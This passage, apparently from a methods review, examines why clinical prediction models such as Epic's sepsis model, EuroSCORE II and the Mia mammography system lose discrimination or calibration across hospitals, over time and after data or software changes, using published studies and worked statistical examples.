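The best-known failure at a new hospital involves a commercial sepsis model that Epic Systems, an American health-records software company, released in 2018. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model is a logistic regression that calculates a score from 0 to 100 from a patient's record every 15 to 20 minutes. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic developed it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

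*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's health system in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of them, and the model's AUROC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model raised an alert in 18% of hospitalisations but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis, and doctors had already given most of those patients timely antibiotics. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 who had not received antibiotics in time.

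The fall from about 0.8 to 0.63 may not be due only to the move to Michigan, because the Michigan data were also three to six years newer than Epic's and the model was tested on a different outcome. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, a co-author of the study, explained that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use differently. Epic had also dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria instead and discarded scores that came too late to be useful. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, and that the disagreement was over how to define sepsis and its onset.

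The model might therefore have scored close to 0.63 at Epic's three health systems under Michigan's rules. Applying both definitions in both places would have shown how much of the gap came from the definition. Epic has since changed its definition. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), the second version of the model is trained using the Sepsis-3 definition, an international set of clinical criteria.

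The model may also have depended on the judgment of the doctors it was supposed to warn. Its inputs include antibiotics, and a doctor who orders antibiotics or a blood culture often already suspects an infection. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues examined this in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), using 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan. They kept the hospital and the model the same and changed only which scores they counted.

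| Scores that counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the first sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one sign of treatment (an order for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test) came before the patient met the sepsis criteria. Changing the time window shifted the AUROC by 0.40 within a single hospital, about twice the gap between Epic's best figure and Michigan's. Two hospitals that count scores from different time windows could therefore report very different results for a model that works equally well at both.

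Even this experiment does not isolate the model's reliance on doctors, because an earlier cut-off also leaves the model with less information. The median patient with sepsis had 79 laboratory and medication orders on record by the time they met the criteria, but only 22 at the first sign of treatment. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders and used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 between the second and third windows, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Because the comparison model never used orders, its fall of 0.09 suggests that earlier prediction is harder. Epic's extra fall of 0.06 is consistent with reliance on orders, but this split is rough because the two models also differ in other ways.

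The scoring method probably also contributed. Kamran and colleagues gave each hospitalisation the highest score it had reached by the cut-off. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours, while the median patient without sepsis stayed for 86 hours and so had many more chances to reach a high score. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), many researchers validate sepsis models this way, and published AUROCs for Epic's original model range from 0.47 to 0.83. Becker's reported in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* that Epic responded to the Michigan findings by saying other organisations had studied the same model under different workflows and published positive results for patients.

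The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study that compared the model's performance across nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 encounters between 2020 and 2022. The model did worse at hospitals with higher rates of sepsis, cancer, or multiple illnesses. The researchers suggested that sepsis may be hard to distinguish from the other problems of very sick patients. That is plausible, but hospitals that treat many cancer patients also tend to have more sepsis and more patients with several illnesses. Nine hospitals are too few to separate the effects of these features from one another, or from the effects of anything else that large referral centres share.

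The same difficulty arises with the second version of the model, which Epic released in 2022. Epic says 731 hospitals were using it as of August 2025. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters at four American health systems.

| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | AUROC |
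|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 39% | 30% | 0.82 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 44% | 15% | 0.85 |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 72% | 10% | 0.90 |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 60% | 20% | 0.92 |

Wong, Currey and colleagues offer three explanations for the spread. Sepsis that begins outside the hospital may be easier to predict than sepsis that begins on a ward. Michigan and Oregon contributed only specialist referral centres, whose patients are more complex. The model cannot make reliable predictions in the first hour without a blood count, and hospitals differ in their ability to get one that quickly. The first two explanations both separate Michigan and Oregon from the other two systems, so these data cannot show which is right. The third fits the results less well, since MetroHealth excluded more cases than Oregon and still had the highest AUROC.

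The alerts may also have affected the results. The study's definition of sepsis requires a culture and antibiotics, so a doctor who responds to an alert by ordering both can help make the patient count as a sepsis case. Sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels after the new version went live, which is evidence against a large effect. Each health system had also tuned the model on its own past patients before using it, so the four rows of the table describe four somewhat different models as well as four groups of hospitals.

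Comparing the two versions leaves fewer possible explanations. The old version ran silently on the same patients, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84, and the new version's AUROC was higher at every site. The patients, hospitals and definition of sepsis were the same for both, so they can't explain the improvement, but the new algorithm, the new inputs or the local tuning could. The new version still had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures.

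Researchers have published at least eight explanations for this product's uneven performance: billing-code labels, the timing of onset, reliance on doctors' orders, sparse early data, sicker patients, sepsis that begins in hospital, missing blood counts and the influence of the alerts. Most of them could be true at once. The unevenness extends beyond sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) covers five of the company's models, including ones for readmission and missed appointments, and reports AUROCs that varied widely and were lower than Epic's own figures.

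### What many hospitals add

A test at one new hospital does not show how much performance might differ at the next. The estimate for the tested hospital may also be imprecise if few patients there had the outcome. Debray, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, cite a review of covid-19 models in which 79% of the published validations had fewer than 100 patients with the outcome. With data from several hospitals, analysts can separate chance variation from real differences in performance, then estimate the range in which a new hospital's performance is likely to fall.

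That range is called a prediction interval. It comes from a random-effects meta-analysis, which treats each hospital's true AUROC as a draw from a distribution. For K hospitals, the 95% prediction interval is approximately

mean ± t(K−2) · √(τ² + SE²)

Here the mean is the average AUROC across hospitals, and SE is its standard error. τ is the standard deviation of the true AUROCs between hospitals, excluding the sampling error within each one. t(K−2) is the 97.5th percentile of the t distribution with K − 2 degrees of freedom, which widens the interval when there are few hospitals.

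Suppose analysts test a model at ten hospitals and find a mean AUROC of 0.80, a τ of 0.04 and an SE of 0.013. The square root of τ² + SE² is √(0.0016 + 0.00017) = 0.042, and t(8) is 2.31, so the margin is 2.31 × 0.042 = 0.097. The model's AUROC at an eleventh hospital would probably lie between about 0.70 and 0.90. The confidence interval for the mean is much narrower, at roughly 0.77 to 0.83, but it describes average performance across hospitals, not the likely range at an individual hospital.

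Data from more hospitals would give more precise estimates of the average and of τ, but the prediction interval would stay wide because the hospitals would still differ from one another. With 100 hospitals and the same τ, the SE would fall to about 0.004, but the interval would still run from 0.72 to 0.88.

Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for predicting death from covid-19 that researchers tested in 24 cohorts from 16 countries. The average c-statistic was 0.77, with a prediction interval of 0.63 to 0.87. The prediction interval for the ratio of observed to predicted deaths was 0.23 to 1.89. A new hospital could therefore see anywhere from about a quarter to nearly twice the number of deaths the model predicted.

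The calculation assumes that the new hospital resembles a random draw from the same population as the first ten. If those ten were a varied sample of American teaching hospitals, this would be reasonable for another American teaching hospital, but much less so for a rural clinic or for the same ten hospitals after they changed record systems. The formula also assumes that the true AUROCs are roughly normally distributed, which is hard to check with ten hospitals.

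Even when these assumptions hold, the interval does not show what causes the differences between hospitals. Suppose five of the ten hospitals use an old blood analyser and have a true AUROC of 0.84, while the other five use a new one and have a true AUROC of 0.76. The mean is 0.80 and the standard deviation is 0.04. Ten hospitals with identical analysers, half with mostly simple cases and half with mostly complex ones, could produce the same figures. In the first case, an eleventh hospital could narrow its expected AUROC from between 0.70 and 0.90 to either 0.84 or 0.76 by checking which analyser it owns. In the second, knowing the analyser would not help. Analysts can look for such patterns by comparing hospitals with and without a given feature, but hospital features tend to occur together, which was also the problem for the researchers with nine hospitals and one sepsis model.

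### Why no model is finally validated

Van Calster and colleagues conclude from such variation that no prediction model is ever truly validated, because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time. A good result at one hospital therefore shows only how well the model performed there at the time of the test.

Analysts could easily mistake a difference in measurement for a difference in patients. In a study of 2,407 patients with ovarian tumours, 40 clinicians at 19 hospitals recorded whether each patient was using hormonal therapy. The share recorded as users ranged from about 0 to 20% across clinicians. A later survey found that the clinicians disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy, and that those who recorded more of it had asked about it more thoroughly. Without the survey, someone comparing two of these hospitals might reasonably have concluded that their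 patients differed. More careful measurement can even make a model perform worse if the model was fitted to data that had been measured less carefully.

Analysts can sometimes explain part of a drop. In an external validation of 104 cardiovascular models, the median c-statistic fell from 0.76 in the development data to 0.64. Van Calster and colleagues attribute about a third of that fall to the test patients, who came from clinical trials and were more alike than the development patients. The rest could have come from overfitting, changes in treatment, differences in measurement or a mixture of these.

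Van Calster and colleagues say that a model is "never truly validated", but they would still consider good discrimination and calibration in tens of varied locations, with recent data and little variation between locations, an important and reassuring finding. No finite number of tests can guarantee the next result, and they do not ask for such a guarantee. A single study is also useful if it is large enough to show whether the predicted risks were accurate in that setting. They want researchers to spend less effort on new models and more on testing promising ones widely, and they want each hospital to validate a model locally before adopting it. They also question the rule at some journals that every paper on a new model must include an external validation, because it may encourage developers to report whichever single setting gave a favourable result.

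## Observation: what tests on later years have found

Temporal validation keeps the hospital the same, but the patients, treatments, devices and codes that differ between hospitals also change at a single hospital over the years. The way doctors respond to the model changes too, so the test is not necessarily a cleaner experiment than one at a new hospital.

Hospitals often keep no record of these changes. *Development and Temporal Validation of Staged Prediction Models* (2026) describes a model that predicts lung failure after surgery for thymus tumours. Researchers built and tested it on data from more than two decades of patients, but they could not quantify the effect of any single change in practice because they lacked consistent information on when surgical, anaesthetic and imaging protocols had changed.

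Several changes can also happen at the same time. *The silent trial* describes a model that reads images of obstructed kidneys. Its performance dropped sharply when researchers ran it on new patients without using the results in care. The new patients were younger (35 weeks old on average, compared with 61), more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right, and the images looked different even after identical processing. Adding age and side to the model's inputs improved the AUROC only slightly. This makes the images a more likely cause, but it doesn't rule out differences that nobody measured.

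The number of years between training and testing does not reliably show how much has changed. In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* (2026), researchers in Hong Kong trained a separate model on each year of data from 2008 to 2017 and tested all ten on patients from 2018. The model trained on 2008 data had the lowest AUROC for predicting death (0.852), but the model trained on 2013 data had the highest (0.881), slightly above the one trained on 2017 data (0.878).

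### Stable rankings, more alerts

*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) follows models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals through the pandemic. Hospital M is a community hospital with 189,775 cases, and hospital H is a heart and diabetes centre with 180,976. The researchers trained a separate model for each condition at each hospital, then tested it on later years. They found no significant difference in AUROC between any two years, for any condition at either hospital.

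| Year | Patients with sepsis, M | AUROC, M | Patients with an alert, M | AUROC, H | Patients with an alert, H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1.7% | 0.963 | 11.9% | – | – |
| 2019 | 1.5% | 0.964 | 13.1% | 0.974 | 12.8% |
| 2020 | 1.2% | 0.955 | 14.7% | 0.981 | 12.5% |
| 2021 | 1.7% | 0.956 | 17.2% | 0.984 | 12.8% |

Sepsis was as common at M in 2021 as in 2018, but the share of patients who triggered an alert had risen by 45%. The yearly figures show that the rise began before the pandemic, though someone who saw only those for 2019 and 2021 might well blame covid-19. The researchers suggest that alerts rose because patients' records contained more observations each year. But records also grew at H, where alerts did not increase, so longer records can't be the whole explanation.

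Calibration also changed for some conditions. At M, the predicted risks of sepsis and delirium drifted away from the observed frequencies among high-risk patients, while those for kidney injury did not. To check whether kidney injury looked stable only because it was more common, the researchers reduced its data to a smaller sample with a lower incidence, and still found no drift. They suspect that the outcome labels explain the difference, since the labels for sepsis and delirium came from discharge codes and those for kidney injury from laboratory criteria, but they did not test this.

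The stable AUROCs do show that the models kept ranking patients about as well as before, within the precision of the data. If M's cases were spread evenly over the study's 13 years, about 220 patients a year had sepsis, and a change in AUROC of less than about 0.025 would not have been significant. The researchers scored each patient at the end of the stay, because discharge codes don't record when a condition began. The results therefore describe how well the models recognise sepsis from a complete record. This ability may decline less over time than the ability to predict sepsis early.

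The researchers also found no significant change in net benefit, a measure that counts true alerts and subtracts false ones weighted by p/(1 − p), where p is the risk at which the model raises an alert. At M's threshold for sepsis, 2.67%, the weight is 0.027. Five extra false alerts per 100 patients therefore reduce net benefit only as much as losing 0.14 true alerts. That weighting may be reasonable for a disease as dangerous as sepsis, but the ward staff still have many more alerts to answer.

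Newer studies have found the same contrast between ranking and calibration. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* (2026) follows a model that identifies severe tooth loss in a large American health survey. Between 2016 and 2024, its AUROC fell only from 0.864 to 0.850, while the ratio of observed to predicted cases fell from 1.01 to 0.79. In *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* (2026), neither the outcome nor any of the model's six inputs differed significantly between the original patients and 152 later ones. The AUROC was good, at 0.88, but the calibration slope was only 0.58. Monitoring only the inputs would not have revealed the poor calibration. However, the low slope may be due to overfitting rather than to any change over time.

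A model can stay accurate while the relationships behind it change. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* (2026) uses a registry of intensive-care patients in Silesia from 2010 to 2020. Fifteen of 37 adjusted associations between patients' characteristics and death differed significantly between eras. Yet in later patients a model's discrimination held, its calibration slope stayed near 1, and only its intercept changed. The researchers explain that the changes in the associations partly cancelled out. They might not do so in a model that used only a few of those characteristics.

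### Dutch heart surgery, quarter by quarter

EuroSCORE II predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Its developers built it from data on 22,381 patients in 43 countries and published it in 2012. *Dynamics in cardiac surgery* (van Dijk, Leeuwenberg and colleagues, 2023) tested it in three-month intervals on 103,404 operations in the Netherlands from 2013 to 2019.

The model's c-statistic stayed between 0.82 and 0.89, above the 0.81 from its development. The model overestimated mortality in every quarter, with a ratio of observed to predicted deaths between 0.50 and 0.95.

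Part of that range is noise. About 103 patients died in an average quarter, so if the true ratio had been constant at 0.73, chance alone would have put the ratio between 0.59 and 0.87 in most quarters. Someone who compared one quarter from 2013 with one from 2019 could easily have reported a trend that wasn't there.

The full series is better evidence about when the problem began. The model already predicted too many deaths in 2013, so later changes in Dutch surgery can't have started it. The cause must be a difference between the Dutch patients of 2013 and the patients used to build the model, and identifying it involves all the difficulties of comparing places. The Dutch data had nearly twice the share of urgent and emergency operations (44% against 23%) but lower mortality (2.8% against 3.9%). Dutch care may have been better, and Dutch surgeons may also have called operations urgent more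 readily, which would raise the predicted risks of otherwise identical patients.

The patients changed after 2013. The share of operations planned in advance fell from 75% to 54%, and the share of patients with no heart failure or only the mildest class rose from 27% to 33%. Van Dijk and colleagues found that these changes did not substantially alter the model's performance. Some of the trends may come from record-keeping, because the heart-failure class was missing for 30% of patients and the data had more gaps in the first two years than later.

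### Later patients or a different data feed

Researchers usually build a model on data from a research database, where staff have had time to complete and correct the records. In use, the model runs on live data. Comparing its performance on last year's research data with its performance on this year's live data therefore mixes the effects of the change in year and the change in data source.

In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) separated the effect of the data source from that of other changes for a model that predicts infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that often spreads in hospitals. They ran the model on live data at the University of Michigan's hospital from July 2020 to June 2021, then later extracted the same patients' records from the research database and ran it again.

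| Patients | Data | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | Research database | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| 2020–21 | Research database | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| 2020–21 | Live | 0.767 | 0.189 |

The first two rows differ only in the patients and the period they come from, and the last two differ only in the data feed. The AUROC fell by 0.011 overall. The change of year raised it by 0.005, and the switch to live data lowered it by 0.016. Ötles and colleagues concluded that the data feed was mainly responsible for the drop.

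By the Brier score, however, the change of year accounts for 0.023 of the total worsening of about 0.026, and the live feed for only 0.003. The results differ because the two measures respond to different aspects of performance. Fewer than 1% of the patients became infected, so a model that gave everyone the average risk would have had a Brier score below 0.01. The model's Brier scores of 0.16 and 0.19 show that its outputs were far too high to serve as probabilities in either year. The score worsened mostly because the outputs for uninfected patients rose further.

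The AUROC result is also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from −0.033 to 0.056, so there may have been no drop. But the design is good, and the researchers found specific faults in the live feed. When they replaced the live data on patients' past medication with the database version for the first half of the period, the AUROC rose from 0.769 to 0.787. Careful preparation may not prevent such faults. *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results* (2025) mapped each input from old data to live data and still found that the distributions differed.

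Even a perfect split of this kind leaves everything that changed between the two years in one lump, including the pandemic.

### What a known date adds

If a hospital measures performance every month, it can see when a change began and look for an event on that date. The comparison is most useful over a short period around the event, because slow changes such as an ageing population have little time to act. A site that did not experience the event can serve as a control:

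effect = (after − before) at the changed site − (after − before) at the unchanged site

Suppose a model's error rises from 14% to 20% in the weeks after a hospital replaces its record system. At a neighbouring hospital that kept its old system, the error rises from 14% to 16% over the same weeks, perhaps because of influenza. The estimated effect of the new system is 6 − 2 = 4 percentage points. This estimate assumes that the error would have risen by the same amount at both hospitals without the new system.

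In 2008 the Boston hospital behind the MIMIC dataset switched its intensive-care records to new software, which gave every measurement a new code. Heart rate, for instance, went from item 211 to item 220045. Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, obtained the true years of care, which the public dataset hides. They trained models to predict death using data from all earlier years and tested them on the next year. With the raw codes, one type of model's AUROC fell as much as 0.29 below its value in the first test year, and performance dropped rapidly after the switch. When the researchers grouped codes for the same measurement, the largest fall was 0.06.

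Both versions of the model were tested on the same patients and treatments in the same years, so changes in care alone can't explain the gap between 0.29 and 0.06. The grouping also reduced 181 measurements to 68, which may have helped in other ways, but the timing suggests that the gap came from the codes.

The American switch to new diagnosis codes in October 2015 is a later example. Lee, Yin and Zhang (2023), in *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records*, trained a model on insurance claims up to 2013 to predict heart failure and stroke. Its monthly AUROC declined slowly at first, then rapidly from October to December 2015. Some diagnoses became about twice as common in the data after the switch, even though the researchers had translated the old codes into new ones. Because the switch was national, no comparison group stayed on the old codes,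 so anything else that changed in American insurance claims that autumn could have contributed to the decline.

Delays make the date of a performance drop harder to interpret, but they can also help separate causes. Lee and colleagues predicted diagnoses 90, 180 or 360 days ahead. In the 360-day version, a patient assessed in October 2014 would receive the diagnosis in October 2015, under the new codes. A problem with the outcome codes should therefore appear about a year before the switch, or three months before it in the 90-day version. A problem with the input codes should build up after the switch, as new visits enter each patient's history. A rapid fall that starts in October 2015 fits a problem with the input codes better.

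Seasonal variation and curved trends can also look like the effect of an event. *C. difficile* infections vary over the year, so Ötles and colleagues compared each month with the same month a year earlier. *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems* fits straight lines to the frequency of diagnoses before and after the 2015 switch, and warns that this method can find a break where the true trend only curves.

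An average can also stay almost constant while the rates within subgroups change. When the Australian state of New South Wales moved from film to digital mammography, the number of women called back for more tests rose only from 58.6 to 59.8 per 1,000 screens, according to *The impact of the BreastScreen NSW transition from film to digital mammography*. But among women having their first screen it rose from 102 to 130 per 1,000, while among the rest it fell from 51.4 to 48.6.

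The length of the comparison period matters as well. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, looked for shifts at seven Toronto hospitals by comparing the distribution of a model's predictions between periods. They found no shift for the pandemic as a whole, but found one in April 2020, during the first wave. They also found none when two hospitals upgraded their test for troponin, a marker of heart damage, but changes in how often one hospital ordered two other blood tests did produce shifts. A new device is therefore not always the most disruptive change, at least for a model that may depend more on which tests doctors order than on a particular assay.

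### A software upgrade in Scottish breast screening

One of the clearest cases with known dates comes from a breast-screening service in the Grampian region of Scotland. Researchers ran a commercial AI system called Mia on 55,916 past screens from April 2016 to March 2019. Mia scores each set of breast X-rays between 0 and 1, and the service would recall a woman for more tests if her score passed a threshold. The researchers did not update Mia during the study.

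Mia ranked the screens well, with an AUROC of 0.95. But at the manufacturer's preset threshold, it would have recalled 47.7% of the women, while the service had recalled 5.0%. The manufacturer then used a sample of local screens to set a higher threshold. With that threshold, Mia's recall rate rose suddenly on a different date for each of four X-ray machines. The image files showed that each machine had moved from version 1.7 of its software to version 1.8 on the date its recall rate jumped.

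| Monthly recall rate | Version 1.7 | Version 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | 8.3–13.2% | 23.8–38.6% |
| First human reader | 3.8–6.9% | 2.5–7.9% |

The staggered upgrade dates are strong evidence that the upgrades caused the jumps. A new referral policy or a seasonal change would probably have affected all four machines at once. Any other cause would have had to reach each machine at about the time of its upgrade. The human readers are a useful control because they looked at the same women's images. If more of those images had suddenly looked suspicious, the readers should have recalled more women too. A fifth machine kept the old software, but it adds little because it contributed few screens and the researchers left it out of their before-and-after chart.

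Experiments that deliberately alter images support this explanation. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) simulated an upgrade that sharpened mammograms, which abruptly shifted the balance between missed cancers and false alarms. The direction of the effect can depend on the model. In *The impact of updated imaging software*, Cai, Golatta and colleagues (2025) measured the same breast lumps with old and new ultrasound software, and two models did better with the new software while one did worse.

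The Scottish data do not show which part of the upgrade was responsible, since version 1.8 included several enhancements. They also provide little evidence on whether Mia became worse at ranking women, because only 66 of the cancers found at screening came after the upgrades. The manufacturer's remedy, which did not depend on knowing either, was to set a separate threshold for each software version, 0.27 for the old and 0.43 for the new. With these thresholds, on screens that had not been used to set them, Mia had a recall rate of 13.0% and flagged 91% of the cancers that screening had found.

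This kind of recalibration may often be needed. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that a live trial of Google's mammography system at 12 British sites also found a shift that required a new threshold.

The upgrade cannot explain Mia's first result in Grampian, a 47.7% recall rate at the preset threshold. Only 18% of the screens came after an upgrade, so even if Mia had recalled every one of those women, it must also have recalled at least 36% of the women screened before. The X-ray machines are a plausible cause, because they were a newer model than the one from the same maker that Mia's manufacturer had used to calibrate it. But Mia had also not been used before with these women, staff or imaging routine, and there were no earlier Mia results from this service for comparison.

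## Performance patterns: clues to the kind of shift

Reading AUROC together with the calibration intercept, the calibration slope and the spread of predicted risks can rule out some causes, because an explanation that fits a fall in AUROC may not fit the other measures.

### The c-statistic to expect at the new hospital

A model ranks patients more easily when their risks vary widely than when they are similar. To account for this, analysts can calculate the model-based c-statistic, which measures how well the model would rank the target's patients if all its predicted risks were correct there. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* (Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg, 2016) describes the method. The analyst simulates an outcome for each patient, using the predicted risk as its probability, and computes the c-statistic from the simulated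 outcomes instead of the real ones, repeating the simulation at least 100 times.

For a large group of patients, a formula gives the same result:

model-based c = 1/2 + D / (4m(1 − m))

Here m is the average predicted risk, and D is the average difference in predicted risk between two patients picked at random.

Suppose half of hospital A's patients have a risk of 10% and half have a risk of 50%, for an average of 0.3. Two random patients come from different groups half the time, and their risks then differ by 0.4, so the average difference, D, is 0.2 and the c-statistic is 0.5 + 0.2/0.84 = 0.74. At hospital B, half the patients have a risk of 20% and half have a risk of 40%. The average risk is still 0.3, but D is only 0.1, and the c-statistic is 0.62. Even a model that predicted every patient's risk exactly at both hospitals would have a c-statistic 0.12 lower at hospital B.

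Suppose the observed c-statistic at B is 0.56. This would happen if 25% of the patients with a predicted risk of 20% had the outcome, and 35% of those with a predicted risk of 40%. Of the total fall of 0.18, 0.12 would then occur because B's patients are more alike and 0.06 because the predicted risks are wrong.

Refitting the model to B's data with the same inputs gives a benchmark similar to the fresh model that Rockenschaub and colleagues recommend. If the original model performs much worse than the refitted one, the original weights are wrong for B. If the two perform equally well but both fall short of the model-based figure, the inputs predict the outcome less well at B than the original model implies.

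Simulations by Nieboer and colleagues show why the c-statistic is hard to interpret without these benchmarks. In one scenario, the target's patients varied 1.5 times as much as the source's, but the model's single input had only two-thirds of the effect it had in the source. The two changes cancelled out, and the c-statistic stayed at 0.92. The model-based figure rose to 0.96, and the gap between the two revealed the fault. In another scenario, the input had the same effect in both places, but the target's patients varied less. The c-statistic fell to 0.88, and the model-based figure fell with it.

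The simulations also tested a published method that uses only the c-statistic to assess whether a model can be used in a new population. The method rejected the model in 1–3% of samples when the model's coefficients (the weights on its inputs) were wrong, and in 18–39% when they were right.

### Head injuries, blood clots and heart disease

Nieboer and colleagues then applied the benchmarks to real patients with traumatic brain injury. They fitted a model to one trial's data to predict death within six months from age, motor response and the reaction of the pupils. Its c-statistic was 0.71 in that trial and ranged from 0.64 to 0.85 in 14 other studies. Six of the 14 show the variety:

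| Study | Model-based c | Observed c | Refitted c |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIN | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| PEG | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| HIT I | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| HIT II | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| PHARMOS | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| APOE | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The researchers attributed the fall to 0.68 in SLIN mainly to case mix. In the PEG and TIUS studies, where the c-statistic had risen, they found no important fault in the coefficients. In eight others, they found that wrong coefficients had a substantial influence. They did not discuss the remaining three individually, but in each the observed c-statistic was 0.05 to 0.08 below the model-based one, which also suggests that the coefficients were wrong.

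In five of the eight studies, the model's coefficients were wrong but it ranked patients better than its predicted risks implied, because the inputs were more strongly related to death than the coefficients reflected. This difference was largest in APOE. A stable c-statistic can also hide wrong coefficients. In HIT I, it was 0.72, close to the original 0.71, but it would have been 0.77 if the model's risks had been correct. Some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance, since even the original 0.71 had a 95% confidence interval of 0.67 to 0.74.

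*A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies* (Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2015) recommends comparing the patients before looking at the model's performance. One tool for this is a membership model, which uses inputs and outcomes to tell two groups of patients apart, much as de Winkel and colleagues did with their haemorrhage cohorts. A membership c-statistic near 0.5 means the two groups are almost indistinguishable. Debray and colleagues tried this with a model that diagnoses deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in the leg, in general practice patients.

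| Patients | Membership c | Had a clot | Abnormal D-dimer | Model's c | Calibration intercept | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | – | 22% | 69% | 0.79 | 0 | 1 |
| General practice, group 1 | 0.56 | 16% | 72% | 0.76 | −0.52 | 0.90 |
| General practice, group 2 | 0.71 | 13% | 46% | 0.82 | −0.05 | 0.88 |
| Hospital | 0.68 | 23% | 52% | 0.85 | 0.64 | 1.12 |

The model's strongest input is D-dimer, a substance whose level in the blood rises when clots break down. Group 2 had far fewer abnormal D-dimer results and far fewer clots than the development patients, and the intercept is close to 0. The model's inputs therefore account for nearly all of the lower clot rate, as they would under a covariate shift. Group 1 looked almost identical to the development patients but had fewer clots, so the predicted risks were too high. The hospital patients had fewer abnormal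 D-dimer results but as many clots, so the predicted risks were too low.

In the last two groups, p(y|x) must have changed. Debray and colleagues suspect that the model lacks predictors that matter for the hospital patients. That would make sense if general practitioners refer people partly because of signs that the model doesn't use, but the calibration figures cannot confirm this explanation.

Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of cardiovascular disease clinical prediction models*, divided the loss of discrimination in the same way on a much larger scale. In their re-validation of 104 cardiovascular models, using 158 separate tests on clinical-trial patients, the median c-statistic fell from 0.76 to 0.64, and the median model-based c-statistic was 0.68. They attribute about half of the loss to narrower case mix and half to faults in the models. Calculating the shares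 from the three medians gives two-thirds and one-third instead, but the medians come from different sets of tests, because only 111 of the 158 had a c-statistic from the model's development. Van Calster and colleagues put the case-mix share at about a third, so the split is clearly rough.

The drop in performance also varied by disease. For acute coronary syndrome (heart attacks and similar emergencies), the models' discrimination fell from 0.76 to 0.70. Their model-based figure was 0.71, so nearly all of the loss came from case mix, meaning differences in the patients. Clinicians rated how closely each trial's patients resembled those used to build the model. In the closest matches, the models lost 30% of their discrimination above chance, about two-thirds of it through case mix. In the more distant matches, they lost 55%, about half of it through case mix.

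One weakness of the method is that the model-based c-statistic depends on the spread of *predicted* risks, which can change when the patients do not. Suppose B never records one of the model's inputs, and its analysts fill in the average value for everyone. The predicted risks bunch together, the model-based c-statistic falls, and the method wrongly attributes the fall to case mix rather than missing data. Overfitting makes predictions too extreme, which makes the model-based c-statistic too high.

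De Winkel and colleagues attribute the difference between the observed and model-based c-statistics to case mix, while Gulati and colleagues treat it as the model's error. The definition supports Gulati and colleagues, because both c-statistics come from the same patients.

### Which way the causes run

Calibration and discrimination depend on different parts of the joint distribution. Calibration compares predicted risks with p(y|x), while sensitivity, specificity and the AUROC depend on p(x|y). In *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, Van Amsterdam (2025) uses this difference to work out which measure should change when only the case mix changes. He defines a change in case mix as a change in how often each value of the cause occurs, with the mechanism that turns cause into effect staying the same.

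In prognosis, the inputs are often causes of the outcome, as when age and cholesterol affect the risk of a later heart attack. A case-mix change is then a pure covariate shift, with p(y|x) unchanged. Write the model's error for patients of type x as

ξ(x) = |f(x) − P(y = 1|x)|

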